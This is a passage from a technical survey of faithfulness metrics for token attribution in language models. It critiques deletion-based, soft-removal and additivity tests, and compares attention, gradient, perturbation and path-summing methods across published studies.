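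MAS can also penalise correct scores. Suppose the output is $0.8x_1 + 0.4x_2 - 0.2x_3$ and the scores equal the weights. Removing $x_1$ takes the output from 1 to 0.2, but leaves 43% of the total absolute score, because that total counts the score of $x_3$ as 0.2 instead of −0.2. The penalty is the difference, 0.23.

A more basic problem is that MAS can favor worse scores when tokens work together. For $x_1$ AND $x_2$, the Shapley values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 still have half their attribution left when the output reaches 0, so their MAS deletion area is 0.33. The scores 1, 0 and 0 have none left and get 0.17, the best possible area, even though they give the second token no credit. The ordinary deletion area is the same for both, so the size penalty makes the test worse here. *DeltaTrace* and *Tracing the Evidence* nevertheless report MAS for language models, where answers often depend on several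 facts together.

### Removing tokens in proportion to their scores

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, build the sizes into the removal itself. They treat each score $s_i$, which must lie between 0 and 1, as a probability, and multiply the token's embedding $e_i$ by a random mask $b_i$ of zeros and ones:

$$e_i' = e_i \odot b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

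The soft version of sufficiency keeps each coordinate of a token's embedding, independently at random, with probability $q_i = s_i$. The soft version of comprehensiveness uses $q_i = 1 - s_i$ instead, so it removes most of an important token where the first test keeps most of it. A token with a score of 0.3 keeps about 30% of its coordinates in the first test and loses about 30% in the second. Zhao and Aletras hoped that such partly damaged tokens would be less unusual as model inputs than missing ones.

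They measured the change in a class probability, which works badly for generated text. Zhao and Shan found that the probability of one particular next token often fell almost to zero whichever tokens they perturbed, so the drop said little about the attribution. They replaced it with the Hellinger distance between the next-token distributions for the intact and the perturbed prompt. Let $H_{\text{keep}}$ be this distance when $q_i = s_i$, $H_{\text{drop}}$ the distance when $q_i = 1 - s_i$, and $H_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

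$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0} \qquad\qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{drop}}}{H_0}$$

NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both. For example, if $H_0$ is 0.8, $H_{\text{keep}}$ is 0.6 and $H_{\text{drop}}$ is 0.4, then Soft-NS is 0.25 and Soft-NC is 0.5.

Zhao and Aletras's main evidence for the original versions is *diagnosticity*, which is how often a metric gives a higher score to a real attribution than to a random one. Averaged over four classification datasets and five attribution methods, it was 0.529 for Soft-NC against 0.394 for ordinary normalised comprehensiveness, and 0.462 for Soft-NS against 0.349 for ordinary normalised sufficiency. The soft metrics did better, but random choice would give 0.5. Either the metrics are poor at distinguishing good attributions from random ones,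 or many of the attributions were no better than random. Diagnosticity cannot show which, because it rests on the assumption that real attributions are better.

### Random scores win by keeping more text

An attribution that contains no information can get a perfect Soft-NS. If every token has a score of 1, the sufficiency test keeps the whole text, so $H_{\text{keep}}$ is 0 and Soft-NS is 1. The comprehensiveness test removes the whole text, so Soft-NC is also 1.

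Huang and Chan found a milder form of this in practice. They use one random draw per token instead of one per coordinate, so each embedding either survives whole or becomes a zero vector. This gives up the partial damage that was supposed to make the inputs less strange, but it makes the amount of surviving text easy to count. The expected number of tokens kept is just the sum of the scores. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the uncorrected results included:

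| Attribution | Tokens kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Raw attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores get 0.132 on Soft-NS and Integrated Gradients gets 0.089, but random scores keep more than four times as many tokens. The number of tokens doesn't explain all the differences between methods, since Grad-ELLM scores slightly higher than random with fewer tokens, and Integrated Gradients scores much higher than attention with about the same number. The bias is also harder to see in Soft-NC, where removing 80 tokens with random scores does no better than removing 18 with Integrated Gradients.

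### Giving every method the same amount of text

Huang and Chan correct the bias by choosing a target share $\pi$ of tokens to keep and raising every score to a power $\alpha$ that produces it:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

If all the scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, exactly one $\alpha$ works for each $\pi$ between 0 and 1. Every term equals 1 at $\alpha = 0$ and shrinks continuously towards 0 as $\alpha$ grows, so the mean does too, and it takes each value in between exactly once. The right $\alpha$ can be found by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains it. Raising positive scores to a positive power doesn't change their order.

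For example, the scores 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04 have a mean of 0.325, so the uncorrected test keeps 1.3 of the four tokens on average. For $\pi = 0.5$ the right power is 1/2. This changes the scores to 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, so the test keeps two tokens on average.

The corrected metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, apply the earlier formulas to the new scores. For π-Soft-NC, $\pi$ is the expected share of tokens removed. Huang and Chan repeat the test at 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, average over 15 random draws at each value, and report the area under the resulting curve. This requires 285 perturbed prompts for each metric and each output token, so for generated text they test only every fifth token.

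The correction cannot change a score of exactly 0, which stays at 0 for any positive power, so an attribution with zeros for 40% of its tokens can never keep more than 60% of them. Methods that set negative scores to 0 may produce many zeros. Even with the correction, Soft-NC can exceed 1, because a half-emptied prompt may move the output further than an empty one does. For one of Huang and Chan's two main models, every method's π-Soft-NC area on BoolQ was above 1.5, including that of random scores, while the areas on the other four datasets were all below 1. An average over the datasets therefore depends heavily on BoolQ.

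The correction also discards some of the information about size. Two methods can assign different importance to the top token and still get the same result at every $\pi$. For example, raw scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 get the same result as 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04, because each score in the second list is the square of the corresponding score in the first.

Nor do the metrics favour exact sizes. The three attributions of $f_1$ at the start of this section each add up to 1, so at $\pi = 0.25$ they need no correction. Since $f_1$ is a sum, the average output after soft removal is each weight times the probability of keeping its token, added up:

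| Attribution | MAS deletion (lower is better) | Average output kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated | 0.56 | 0.383 |
| Exact | 0.375 | 0.300 |
| Flattened | 0.46 | 0.267 |

MAS ranks the exact scores above the exaggerated ones, while soft removal ranks them below. The comprehensiveness version also ranks the exaggerated scores higher, because it removes tokens with the same probabilities and the average drops are the same three numbers. For any sum, with the expected number of tokens fixed, the scores that do best are a hard cut-off, with 1 for the heaviest tokens and 0 for the rest. Huang and Chan argue that attributions which do well on their metrics will have "well-calibrated probabilities of importance". The sum is a counterexample, at least if we measure the output directly instead of using the Hellinger distance. They found that random scores were the most even and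 did poorly, but this shows only that the metrics don't simply favour evenly spread scores.

In Huang and Chan's experiments, the attribution methods outperformed random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. They suggest that the models may need more context to do the task, or that the methods may put the top tokens in the wrong order. Another possibility is that a prompt made mostly of zero vectors is so unfamiliar to the models that it hardly matters which tokens are kept.

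### Should attention change when tokens disappear?

Huang and Chan run their tests in two ways. With *dynamic routing*, the model recomputes its attention weights from the perturbed prompt. With *fixed routing*, they reuse the attention weights from the intact prompt, so the perturbation changes the information the tokens carry but not how strongly each attention head attends to them.

In the question about the kite's magic number, zeroing "kite" may stop the model from finding the sentence with the digits if routing is dynamic. If routing is fixed, the heads still attend to that sentence, so the digits can reach the output and "kite" looks unimportant.

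Fixed routing helps show which tokens supplied the content, but the model never runs that way in normal use. It may also favour methods that treat attention weights as constants, just as a test with mask tokens may favour methods that use masks. Dynamic routing is the better test of what the output depends on, because a token can also matter by directing attention.

### Do the scores add up?

A more direct way to test sizes is to remove a set of tokens and compare the change in the output with the sum of their scores. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define a property called *sensitivity-n*, which requires that for every set $S$ of $n$ features

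$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = f(x) - f(x \setminus S)$$

Leave-one-out satisfies this condition for $n = 1$ by definition. Completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies, is the case where $S$ contains every feature. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied satisfy the condition for all $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

Since real models rarely do, they drew 100 random sets of features of each size and measured the correlation between the two sides. The correlation for leave-one-out fell steadily as the sets grew. On IMDb reviews, all the methods had almost perfect correlations for a very shallow network, which evidently treated each word separately, but not for a recurrent network. These models are far simpler than current language models. Unlike MAS, the correlation also can't detect a constant added to every score, because this raises the sum for every set of $n$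 features by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses a looser version for language models, in which removing a set of sources with a higher total score should lower the response's probability more. *Infidelity* is stricter. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared error of the prediction:

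$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}a - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input. If $I$ removes whole tokens from an input of ones and zeros, $I^{\top}a$ is the sum of the removed tokens' scores. Lower infidelity is better, and achieving it requires scores on the same scale as the output. Scores equal to ten times the true weights of $f_1$ would give a perfect deletion area but a very high infidelity.

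Which method has the lowest infidelity depends largely on the choice of $I$. Yeh and colleagues proved that leave-one-out is optimal if $I$ removes one feature at a time, that Shapley values are optimal if it removes sets of features with the weights KernelSHAP uses, and that plain gradients are optimal if it makes tiny changes to the input. A low infidelity therefore means little unless the changes resemble those the explanation's user cares about.

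Additive tests fail when tokens interact because one number per token cannot describe what the tokens do together. For $x_1$ OR $x_2$, removing either token alone leaves the output unchanged, which requires scores of 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, which requires scores that add up to 1. If we weight the three removals equally, the best scores are 1/3 each, with an infidelity of 1/9. The Shapley values, 1/2 each, have an infidelity of 1/6. For AND, the best scores are 2/3 each, and the lowest possible infidelity is again 1/9. Nonzero infidelity may therefore come from the model's structure rather than a fault in the attribution, so comparing infidelity between models is as doubtful as comparing raw AOPC.

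*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies the same limit for larger functions made of products of features. It computes lower bounds on the total error of any set of per-feature scores over all possible subsets, and these bounds grow exponentially with the number of features. Part of this growth must come from the number of subsets, which doubles with each new feature, so the average error per subset need not grow at all.

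Their remedy is to score groups of features. They proved that a function with $m$ product terms needs at most $m$ groups for zero error. AND needs one group, $\{x_1, x_2\}$, with a score of 1 that counts only when both tokens are present. OR equals $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, so it needs three groups: each token alone with a score of 1, and the pair with a score of −1. For a language model, nobody knows the right groups in advance. Groups can also overlap, so their scores no longer give a single order in which to delete the tokens.

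## Which methods score best on classification and short outputs?

No family of attribution methods scores best everywhere. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) found gradient methods the most faithful on three kinds of text classifier. But when Saifullah and colleagues (2026) tested document models, simple gradient methods ranked near the bottom. Huang and Chan ran deletion tests on two language models. For both models, attention did well on film reviews and gradients did best on yes/no questions.

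These studies differ in nearly every choice that affects a removal test:

| Comparison | Models | Examples | Target score | Replacement | Random ranking | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | Convolutional, recurrent, BERT | 199 to 9,824 per dataset | Performance on the test set | Mask token | Yes | No |
| Edin and colleagues | 12 classifiers | 400 to 1,000 per dataset | Class probability | Mask token (end-of-sequence for GPT-2) | No | No |
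| Huang and Chan, soft removal | Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-7B | 2,000 per sentiment dataset | Hellinger distance | Zero vector | Yes | Yes |
| Huang and Chan, deletion and insertion | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 2,000 per sentiment dataset | Share of changed labels | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Shilpika and colleagues | Six, up to 1.7B parameters | 7 prompts | Log-probability of the response | Other tokens | No | Yes |
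| Saifullah and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, LiLT, LayoutLMv3 | 50 to 1,000 per dataset | Probability of the predicted label | Least disruptive of several candidates | For AOPC | No |

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are easy to draw as a heat map, and many researchers at first read them as explanations. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation*. According to a summary by Shilpika and colleagues, they found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce similar predictions.

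Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?*, from the same year, came closer to a removal test. They altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and recorded how the predictions changed. Larger weights tended to affect the predictions more, but ranking the weights by their gradients often predicted the effects better than ranking them by size. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing that whether attention explains a prediction depends on how one defines and tests explanation.

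Jain and Wallace's two findings don't settle whether attention is faithful. The weak correlation between attention and gradients shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. The second finding, that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, could also be true of faithful attention. If a review contains "great" twice, a model could move its attention from one to the other without changing its prediction, and each set of weights might accurately describe the computation that used it.

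Deleting input tokens tests attention more directly, and early results were mixed. On the film reviews in the ERASER benchmark, attention scored slightly worse than gradients on comprehensiveness and slightly better on sufficiency.

### Gradients on the classifiers of 2020

Atanasova and colleagues compared nine versions of six attribution methods on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. They trained each model with five random seeds, masked 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, and measured how far performance fell over the whole test set. Gradient methods did best. The perturbation methods and LIME took longer to compute and were, in their words, "considerably less faithful".

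The result depends on how the gradient is turned into one score per token. A token's embedding has hundreds of coordinates, and Input×Gradient produces a number for each. Atanasova and colleagues either averaged these numbers or took the length of the vector they form. For BERT on sentence pairs, using the length scored 0.796 and averaging scored 0.364, compared with 0.201 for random attributions. These figures combine faithfulness with four other properties, such as agreement with human highlights, so they are only a rough guide to faithfulness. Still, the gap between these two versions of Input×Gradient is larger than most gaps between different methods.

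Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. The sign may be another reason. The average equals the dot product of embedding and gradient divided by a constant, so it ranks tokens exactly as the signed form of Input×Gradient does. The length has no sign, so tokens that count strongly against a label rank near the top.

Occlusion, which removes one token at a time, was at a disadvantage in this study because it computed its scores by replacing tokens with zeros, while the test replaced them with mask tokens. The experiments on replacement showed that a method can score worse when it removes tokens differently from the test.

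The convolutional network had the highest faithfulness scores for seven of the nine versions, which Atanasova and colleagues attribute to its simple design. That comparison is doubtful because, as Edin and colleagues later pointed out, each model has its own range of attainable scores.

### DecompX and AttnLRP

Edin and colleagues found that DecompX scored best of eight methods on the longer Yelp reviews. DecompX draws on every layer, while the attention method they tested uses only the final one. The result is more convincing than most because Edin and colleagues did not invent DecompX. Five of the other methods use the same mask tokens as the test, but DecompX doesn't, so that match can't explain its lead.

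Without a random ranking as a baseline, the results don't show how far the weaker methods were above chance. The models tested are also small by current standards.

For larger models, the main early evidence in favour of propagation is *AttnLRP* (2024), which reports that its method was more faithful than the alternatives, including perturbation methods, on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and several image models. Input×Gradient had low faithfulness in these tests, and neither SmoothGrad nor Integrated Gradients solved the problem for large transformers. The models tested are now old, and the comparison comes from the same paper that proposed the method.

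*AttnLRP* attributes much of the trouble with older methods to noisy gradients. That explanation fits image models better than language models. The paper reports pronounced noise in vision transformers but no visible noise in language models, and it applies its noise-reducing rule only to vision transformers. If AttnLRP has a real advantage on text, it probably comes from how the method treats attention and normalisation.

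### Deletion and insertion on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods, including their own Grad-ELLM, on decoders that answer with a single word. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) and single sentences (SST-2), and answering yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ). They removed or restored tokens in 20 steps of 5% each.

Their target score is the share of examples whose label changes, so the usual directions are reversed. A higher area is better for deletion, and a lower one is better for insertion. Counting label changes also discards much of the information in the probabilities. With two classes, a fall in the original label's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't affect the score, but a further fall to 0.49 counts as a full label change.

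The deletion areas were:

| Attribution | Llama, IMDb | Llama, SST-2 | Llama, BoolQ | Mistral, IMDb | Mistral, SST-2 | Mistral, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.355 | 0.278 |
| Value zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.349 | 0.258 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.215 | 0.325 | 0.267 | 0.230 | 0.317 | 0.266 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.305 | 0.296 | 0.197 | 0.282 | 0.304 |
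| Input×Gradient | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.302 |
| Saliency | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.306 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.281 |
| ReAGent | 0.182 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 0.180 | 0.286 | 0.234 |
| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.234 |

An area of 0.35 is better than it looks, because only about half the labels should have changed by the last step. Half the reviews are positive and half negative, and a model that sees no review will probably give every example the same label.

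Attention and value zeroing were the top two methods on both sentiment datasets in both models. On BoolQ the order reversed, with DeepLIFT, Input×Gradient and saliency leading in both models. This may be because answering a yes/no question requires the model to match the question against the passage, and much of that matching may happen before the last layer. Huang and Chan took attention weights only from the last layer, and they did not test this explanation.

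On sentiment, several gradient methods did no better than a random ranking. Saliency scored below random in three of the four columns and matched it in the fourth. The areas for saliency and Integrated Gradients alone would not show this, so every such table should include a random ranking.

The insertion areas give these methods more credit:

| Attribution | Llama, IMDb | Llama, SST-2 | Llama, BoolQ | Mistral, IMDb | Mistral, SST-2 | Mistral, BoolQ |
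|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.085 | 0.182 | 0.189 | 0.086 | 0.186 | 0.156 |
| Value zeroing | 0.083 | 0.175 | 0.190 | 0.097 | 0.190 | 0.197 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.134 | 0.216 | 0.174 | 0.120 | 0.202 | 0.198 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.124 | 0.202 | 0.099 | 0.108 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.129 | 0.202 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Saliency | 0.136 | 0.222 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.209 | 0.104 |
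| Integrated Gradients | 0.128 | 0.217 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| ReAGent | 0.171 | 0.253 | 0.211 | 0.181 | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| Random scores | 0.172 | 0.258 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.265 | 0.223 |

On IMDb with Llama, saliency is slightly worse than random on deletion but clearly better on insertion (0.136 against 0.172 for random). This could be because a long review usually states its verdict more than once. If saliency ranks some of the decisive words highly, restoring them brings the label back early, but deleting them leaves the other statements of the verdict in place.

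ReAGent was close to random almost everywhere, which suggests that its scores with a cap of 32 updates are mostly noise. These results are little evidence of how it would perform with more computation.

The figures for Grad-ELLM above use its flattened attention weights. With the real weights, its average deletion area on Llama rises from 0.269 to 0.284 and its average insertion area falls from 0.175 to 0.158, both improvements. On Mistral the two versions are about equal. Huang and Chan attribute Grad-ELLM's weaker insertion results to its dense scores, in which a little noise can swap the order of two tokens.

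### The same models under soft removal

Huang and Chan's main results use their corrected soft metrics, π-Soft-NS for sufficiency and π-Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. The tests cover the three classification datasets and two generation tasks: answering "why" questions about short stories (TellMeWhy) and continuing Wikipedia biographies (WikiBio).

No method had the best average sufficiency in more than one model. DeepLIFT was best in one of the two smaller models, Input×Gradient and saliency tied for best in the other, and raw attention was best in Llama-3.1-70B. In each of the smaller models, the seven methods other than ReAGent were within 0.02 of one another. Random scores came last on average in all three models, so on this metric the attributions contain some information.

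Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness in every model, but random scores matched or beat three of the eight methods in each smaller model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, random scores beat DeepLIFT, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

In one of the smaller models, this ranking depends almost entirely on BoolQ, where the areas ran from 1.56 to 2.40 and swamped the other four datasets. Leaving BoolQ out changes the averages as follows:

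| Attribution | All five datasets | Without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.550 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.552 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.878 | 0.549 |
| Saliency | 0.878 | 0.543 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.864 | 0.542 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.502 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.567 |
| Value zeroing | 0.766 | 0.568 |
| ReAGent | 0.761 | 0.476 |

Without BoolQ, value zeroing moves from eighth place to first and attention from seventh to second, while Grad-ELLM drops to fourth. Only ReAGent still scores below random. This doesn't justify discarding BoolQ, but the average is a poor basis for choosing a method if removing one dataset changes the ranking this much.

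The other smaller model has no such outlier, and its averages are close together. Grad-ELLM scored 0.520, DeepLIFT 0.517, value zeroing 0.516 and random scores 0.499. On SST-2, random scores beat every method. Grad-ELLM's lead in the 70-billion-parameter model was also small, 0.420 against 0.416 for attention. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers in Grad-ELLM by its results on these metrics, so leads of 0.003 and 0.004 are not good evidence that it is better. When they held the attention weights fixed during the test, Grad-ELLM kept first place on comprehensiveness in one of the smaller models but fell to seventh of nine in the other.

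The averages also don't show where on the curve the attributions help. For SST-2 on Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept about 50% to 65% of the tokens. On comprehensiveness, some beat random scores once the test removed 60% or more. Below 60%, removing the tokens a method ranked highest did about as much damage as removing random tokens. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants a handful of decisive words, because the top few tokens should matter most in that range.

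On the same data, attention and value zeroing do better under ordinary deletion, where they beat random by 0.044 and 0.059 respectively. Part of the difference may come from the zero vectors in the soft test.

### Seven prompts and an averaged replacement

Shilpika and colleagues compared their own averaged-replacement score with Input×Gradient, LIME, occlusion, ReAGent and a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values. They ran the methods on GPT-2, GPT-Neo-1.3B and small versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and measured infidelity, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a deletion curve. In most cases, their method did better than the others or came close.

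This is weak evidence for the method. There are only seven prompts, some of them deliberately misleading (one asks in what year Albert Einstein visited Mars), and without a random ranking for comparison it is hard to know what a good score would be. The deletion test also replaces tokens instead of dropping them, which suits a method that relies on replacing tokens. Shilpika and colleagues call their summary of the deletion curve NAOPC but describe it as the average drop, which is ordinary AOPC. If they didn't normalise it, results for different models are not comparable.

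One of their examples is more informative than the averages because it tests a single score by changing the token that received it. A prompt began with the label "Passage", followed by two sentences about the Cassini space probe and a question about when it was launched. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave the right year but surrounded it with stray punctuation and a comment on grammar. The token "age", the second half of "Passage", had a negative score, meaning the response would have been more likely with another token in its place. The model's top alternative was "entence", as in "Sentence". With the label changed to "Sentence", the model wrote a more coherent answer that began "The answer is 1997".

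Such a test is easy to understand and takes only one new response, but a researcher can easily pick an example that works. A fair version would apply the same change to every token with a strongly negative score and count how often the response improves.

### Document models

Saifullah and colleagues ran the broadest of the 2026 comparisons, testing 13 existing methods and none of their own. The models they used classify scanned documents, label individual words on forms and receipts, or find the answer to a question in a document. BERT and RoBERTa use only the text, LiLT also uses the page layout, and LayoutLMv3 uses the text, the layout and an image of the page. The test sets contain 4,050 documents in total.

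They chose the replacement for each type of input by replacing random parts with several candidates, such as mask tokens, padding or zero vectors, and keeping the one that reduced the model's accuracy least. The idea comes from Hase and colleagues' work on unfamiliar inputs. For AOPC, they removed 1% of the words and image patches at a time and subtracted the result for random removal, so the score measures how much better a method does than chance.

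Occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation (which removes one word or image patch at a time) and Integrated Gradients were the four best methods on average across the faithfulness metrics. Saliency, guided backpropagation, Input×Gradient and DeepLIFT ranked near the bottom on most metrics. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and Saifullah and colleagues advise testing on several datasets and models before preferring one method to another.

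Occlusion and feature ablation had an advantage because the tests used the same replacements as these methods. That can't explain the high rank of attention, which needs no replacement. Occlusion may also benefit from its sliding window, which covers eight tokens and moves four at a time. If the same evidence appears twice within a window, occlusion removes both copies, whereas feature ablation would remove only one, with no effect.

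KernelSHAP did poorly. A document can have hundreds or thousands of features, since text, position, layout and image patches each have their own, and Saifullah and colleagues gave KernelSHAP 200 altered copies from which to estimate all the features' scores. They point out that LIME has the same limitation.

The methods ranked similarly on sufficiency, AOPC and the area between the curves, although some agreement is inevitable because these metrics use overlapping curves. Two other metrics barely distinguished the methods. A strict monotonicity test, which requires each step to change the output in the expected direction, gave nearly every attribution a zero. A version of infidelity that adds noise to the input gave nearly every method the same score.

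Methods that ranked well still disagreed about which features mattered. For LayoutLMv3 on one collection of scanned documents, up to 80% of the features that attention ranked in the top tenth were image patches. Occlusion also attributed the predictions mainly to the image, but Integrated Gradients attributed them mainly to the text. A developer using two of the best-ranked methods to decide whether the model still needs the page image would reach opposite conclusions.

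### Which differences recur?

Raw attention did better in these tests than the 2019 dispute would suggest. It was one of the two best methods for sentiment in both of Huang and Chan's smaller models, among the best for documents, and first on sufficiency in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It also requires only a single forward pass. But it did much worse than gradients on BoolQ insertion and worse than DecompX on ordinary classifiers. Attention weights are also the same for every label, so they can't show which label a word supported.

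Studies disagree on whether gradient or single-removal methods score better. Atanasova and colleagues (2020) ranked gradient methods above occlusion, while Saifullah and colleagues (2026) ranked occlusion above most gradient methods. The models and tasks differ, but two technical choices also favor occlusion in the later study. Occlusion used the same replacement as the test in 2026, but a different one in 2020. Saifullah and colleagues also add up the signed values within each word, which for Input×Gradient gives much the same ranking as the averaging that did badly in 2020. Nobody has rerun either study with the other's settings, so the size of these effects is unknown.

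How faithful Integrated Gradients appears can depend heavily on its computing budget. It was among the four most faithful methods for documents when Saifullah and colleagues used 200 steps, but scored below random on IMDb deletion for both decoders when Huang and Chan used 16. The different tasks may also explain some of this gap. Small budgets may likewise have contributed to the poor results of ReAGent with 32 updates and KernelSHAP with 200 samples. Testing each method at two budgets would help to settle this.

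DeepLIFT and Input×Gradient both do well on BoolQ, but this is closer to one result than two, because their scores on Huang and Chan's deletion test never differ by more than 0.003.

The largest gap is that none of the three 2026 comparisons includes the propagation methods DecompX or AttnLRP. DecompX led on small classifiers in an independent test, and AttnLRP led on larger models in a test by its inventors. The decoder results therefore compare attention, gradients and perturbation, but don't show whether propagation would have beaten them all.

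## Which methods score best when the model reasons at length?

DeltaTrace has the lowest deletion scores on most of the tasks used to compare attribution methods on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers. On multi-step questions it scored 0.070, compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace and 0.249 for leave-one-out. But DeltaTrace matches the deletion test more closely than its competitors, and none of these comparisons includes a random ranking, so the size of its real advantage is uncertain.

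### How reasoning absorbs the attribution

When a model reasons before answering, it can copy its answer from the reasoning, as in the example of the magic number for kite. An attribution of the answer covers all earlier tokens, so the reasoning may receive most of the total score and the prompt little.

Pan and colleagues measured this on a problem where the model must follow a chain of assignments (X1 = V, X2 = X1 and so on) scattered through filler text. AttnLRP gave the reasoning about 80% of the credit for the answer, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. These figures come from a single problem, so they show that the effect exists but not its usual size. *Tracing the Evidence* reports a similar effect for questions about images, where direct attribution gave the image only 0.7% of the credit for the answer.

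Such scores may be accurate, since the answer does depend mostly on the reasoning when the reasoning is held fixed. But someone who wants to know which part of the prompt led to the answer also needs to measure the prompt's indirect effect through the reasoning.

Losing credit to the reasoning tokens worsens a deletion score only when direct effects put the prompt tokens in the wrong order. Evaluators discard the reasoning tokens' scores and rank only the prompt tokens, and that ranking is the same whether the prompt tokens share 5% of the credit or all of it.

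Suppose the answer takes 80% of its credit from the reasoning, 15% directly from the question and 5% directly from the sentence with the magic number. The direct scores then rank the question first. If the reasoning in turn takes 70% of its credit from the sentence and 30% from the question, we can multiply the shares along each path and add them up:

$$\text{sentence: } 0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.61 \qquad \text{question: } 0.15 + 0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.39$$

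The sentence now ranks first.

### Adding up every path

CAGE applies this calculation to a whole response. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build it on top of any ordinary attribution method:

1. For each generated sentence, score every earlier sentence in the prompt and the response.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and divide the rest by their sum so that they add up to 1.
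3. Put these shares in a matrix $A$, with one row for each sentence. The rows for prompt sentences contain only zeros.
4. Add up the credit over all paths.

The entries of $A$ are direct shares, those of $A^2$ are shares that pass through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The total is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum is finite because each step leads to an earlier sentence. In the answer's row, the entries for the prompt sentences add up to 1, so no credit stays in the reasoning.

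That is also a weakness, because a sentence such as "There are 60 minutes in an hour" may come from the model's training and depend very little on the prompt, but CAGE still passes all its credit back. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any part of the prompt that made the response less likely. Walker and Ewetz defend both steps on the grounds that scores can otherwise grow enormously or keep changing sign along a long chain.

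The paper's own test of the division in step 2 gives mixed results. It used 100 examples from MoreHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages and then doing a further step, such as counting the letters in a name. Dropping the division worsened the deletion area from 0.186 to 0.212 with leave-one-out as the base method on Qwen3-8B, but slightly improved it, from 0.351 to 0.346, with a base method that multiplies attention by Integrated Gradients.

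VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence*, adds up paths between tokens instead of sentences:

$$R = \gamma \widehat{W} + \gamma^2 \widehat{W}^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma \widehat{W})^{-1} - I$$

Here $\gamma$ controls how much longer paths count. At the default of $\gamma = 1$, this is the same formula as in CAGE, since $A(I-A)^{-1} = (I-A)^{-1} - I$. The two methods differ in the matrix they start from. For an earlier token $i$ and a later token $j$, VTRACE computes

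$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\max\left(0,\; \sum_h \alpha_{ji}\,\langle \tilde{v}_i, \Delta_j\rangle\right)}{\lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

where $\Delta_j$ is what attention adds to token $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $\alpha_{ji}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $i$. The vector $\tilde{v}_i$ is what token $i$ offers through that head, minus the average for image patches or for prompt text, whichever $i$ belongs to. The score is high if token $i$ pushes $j$ in the direction in which attention as a whole moved it.

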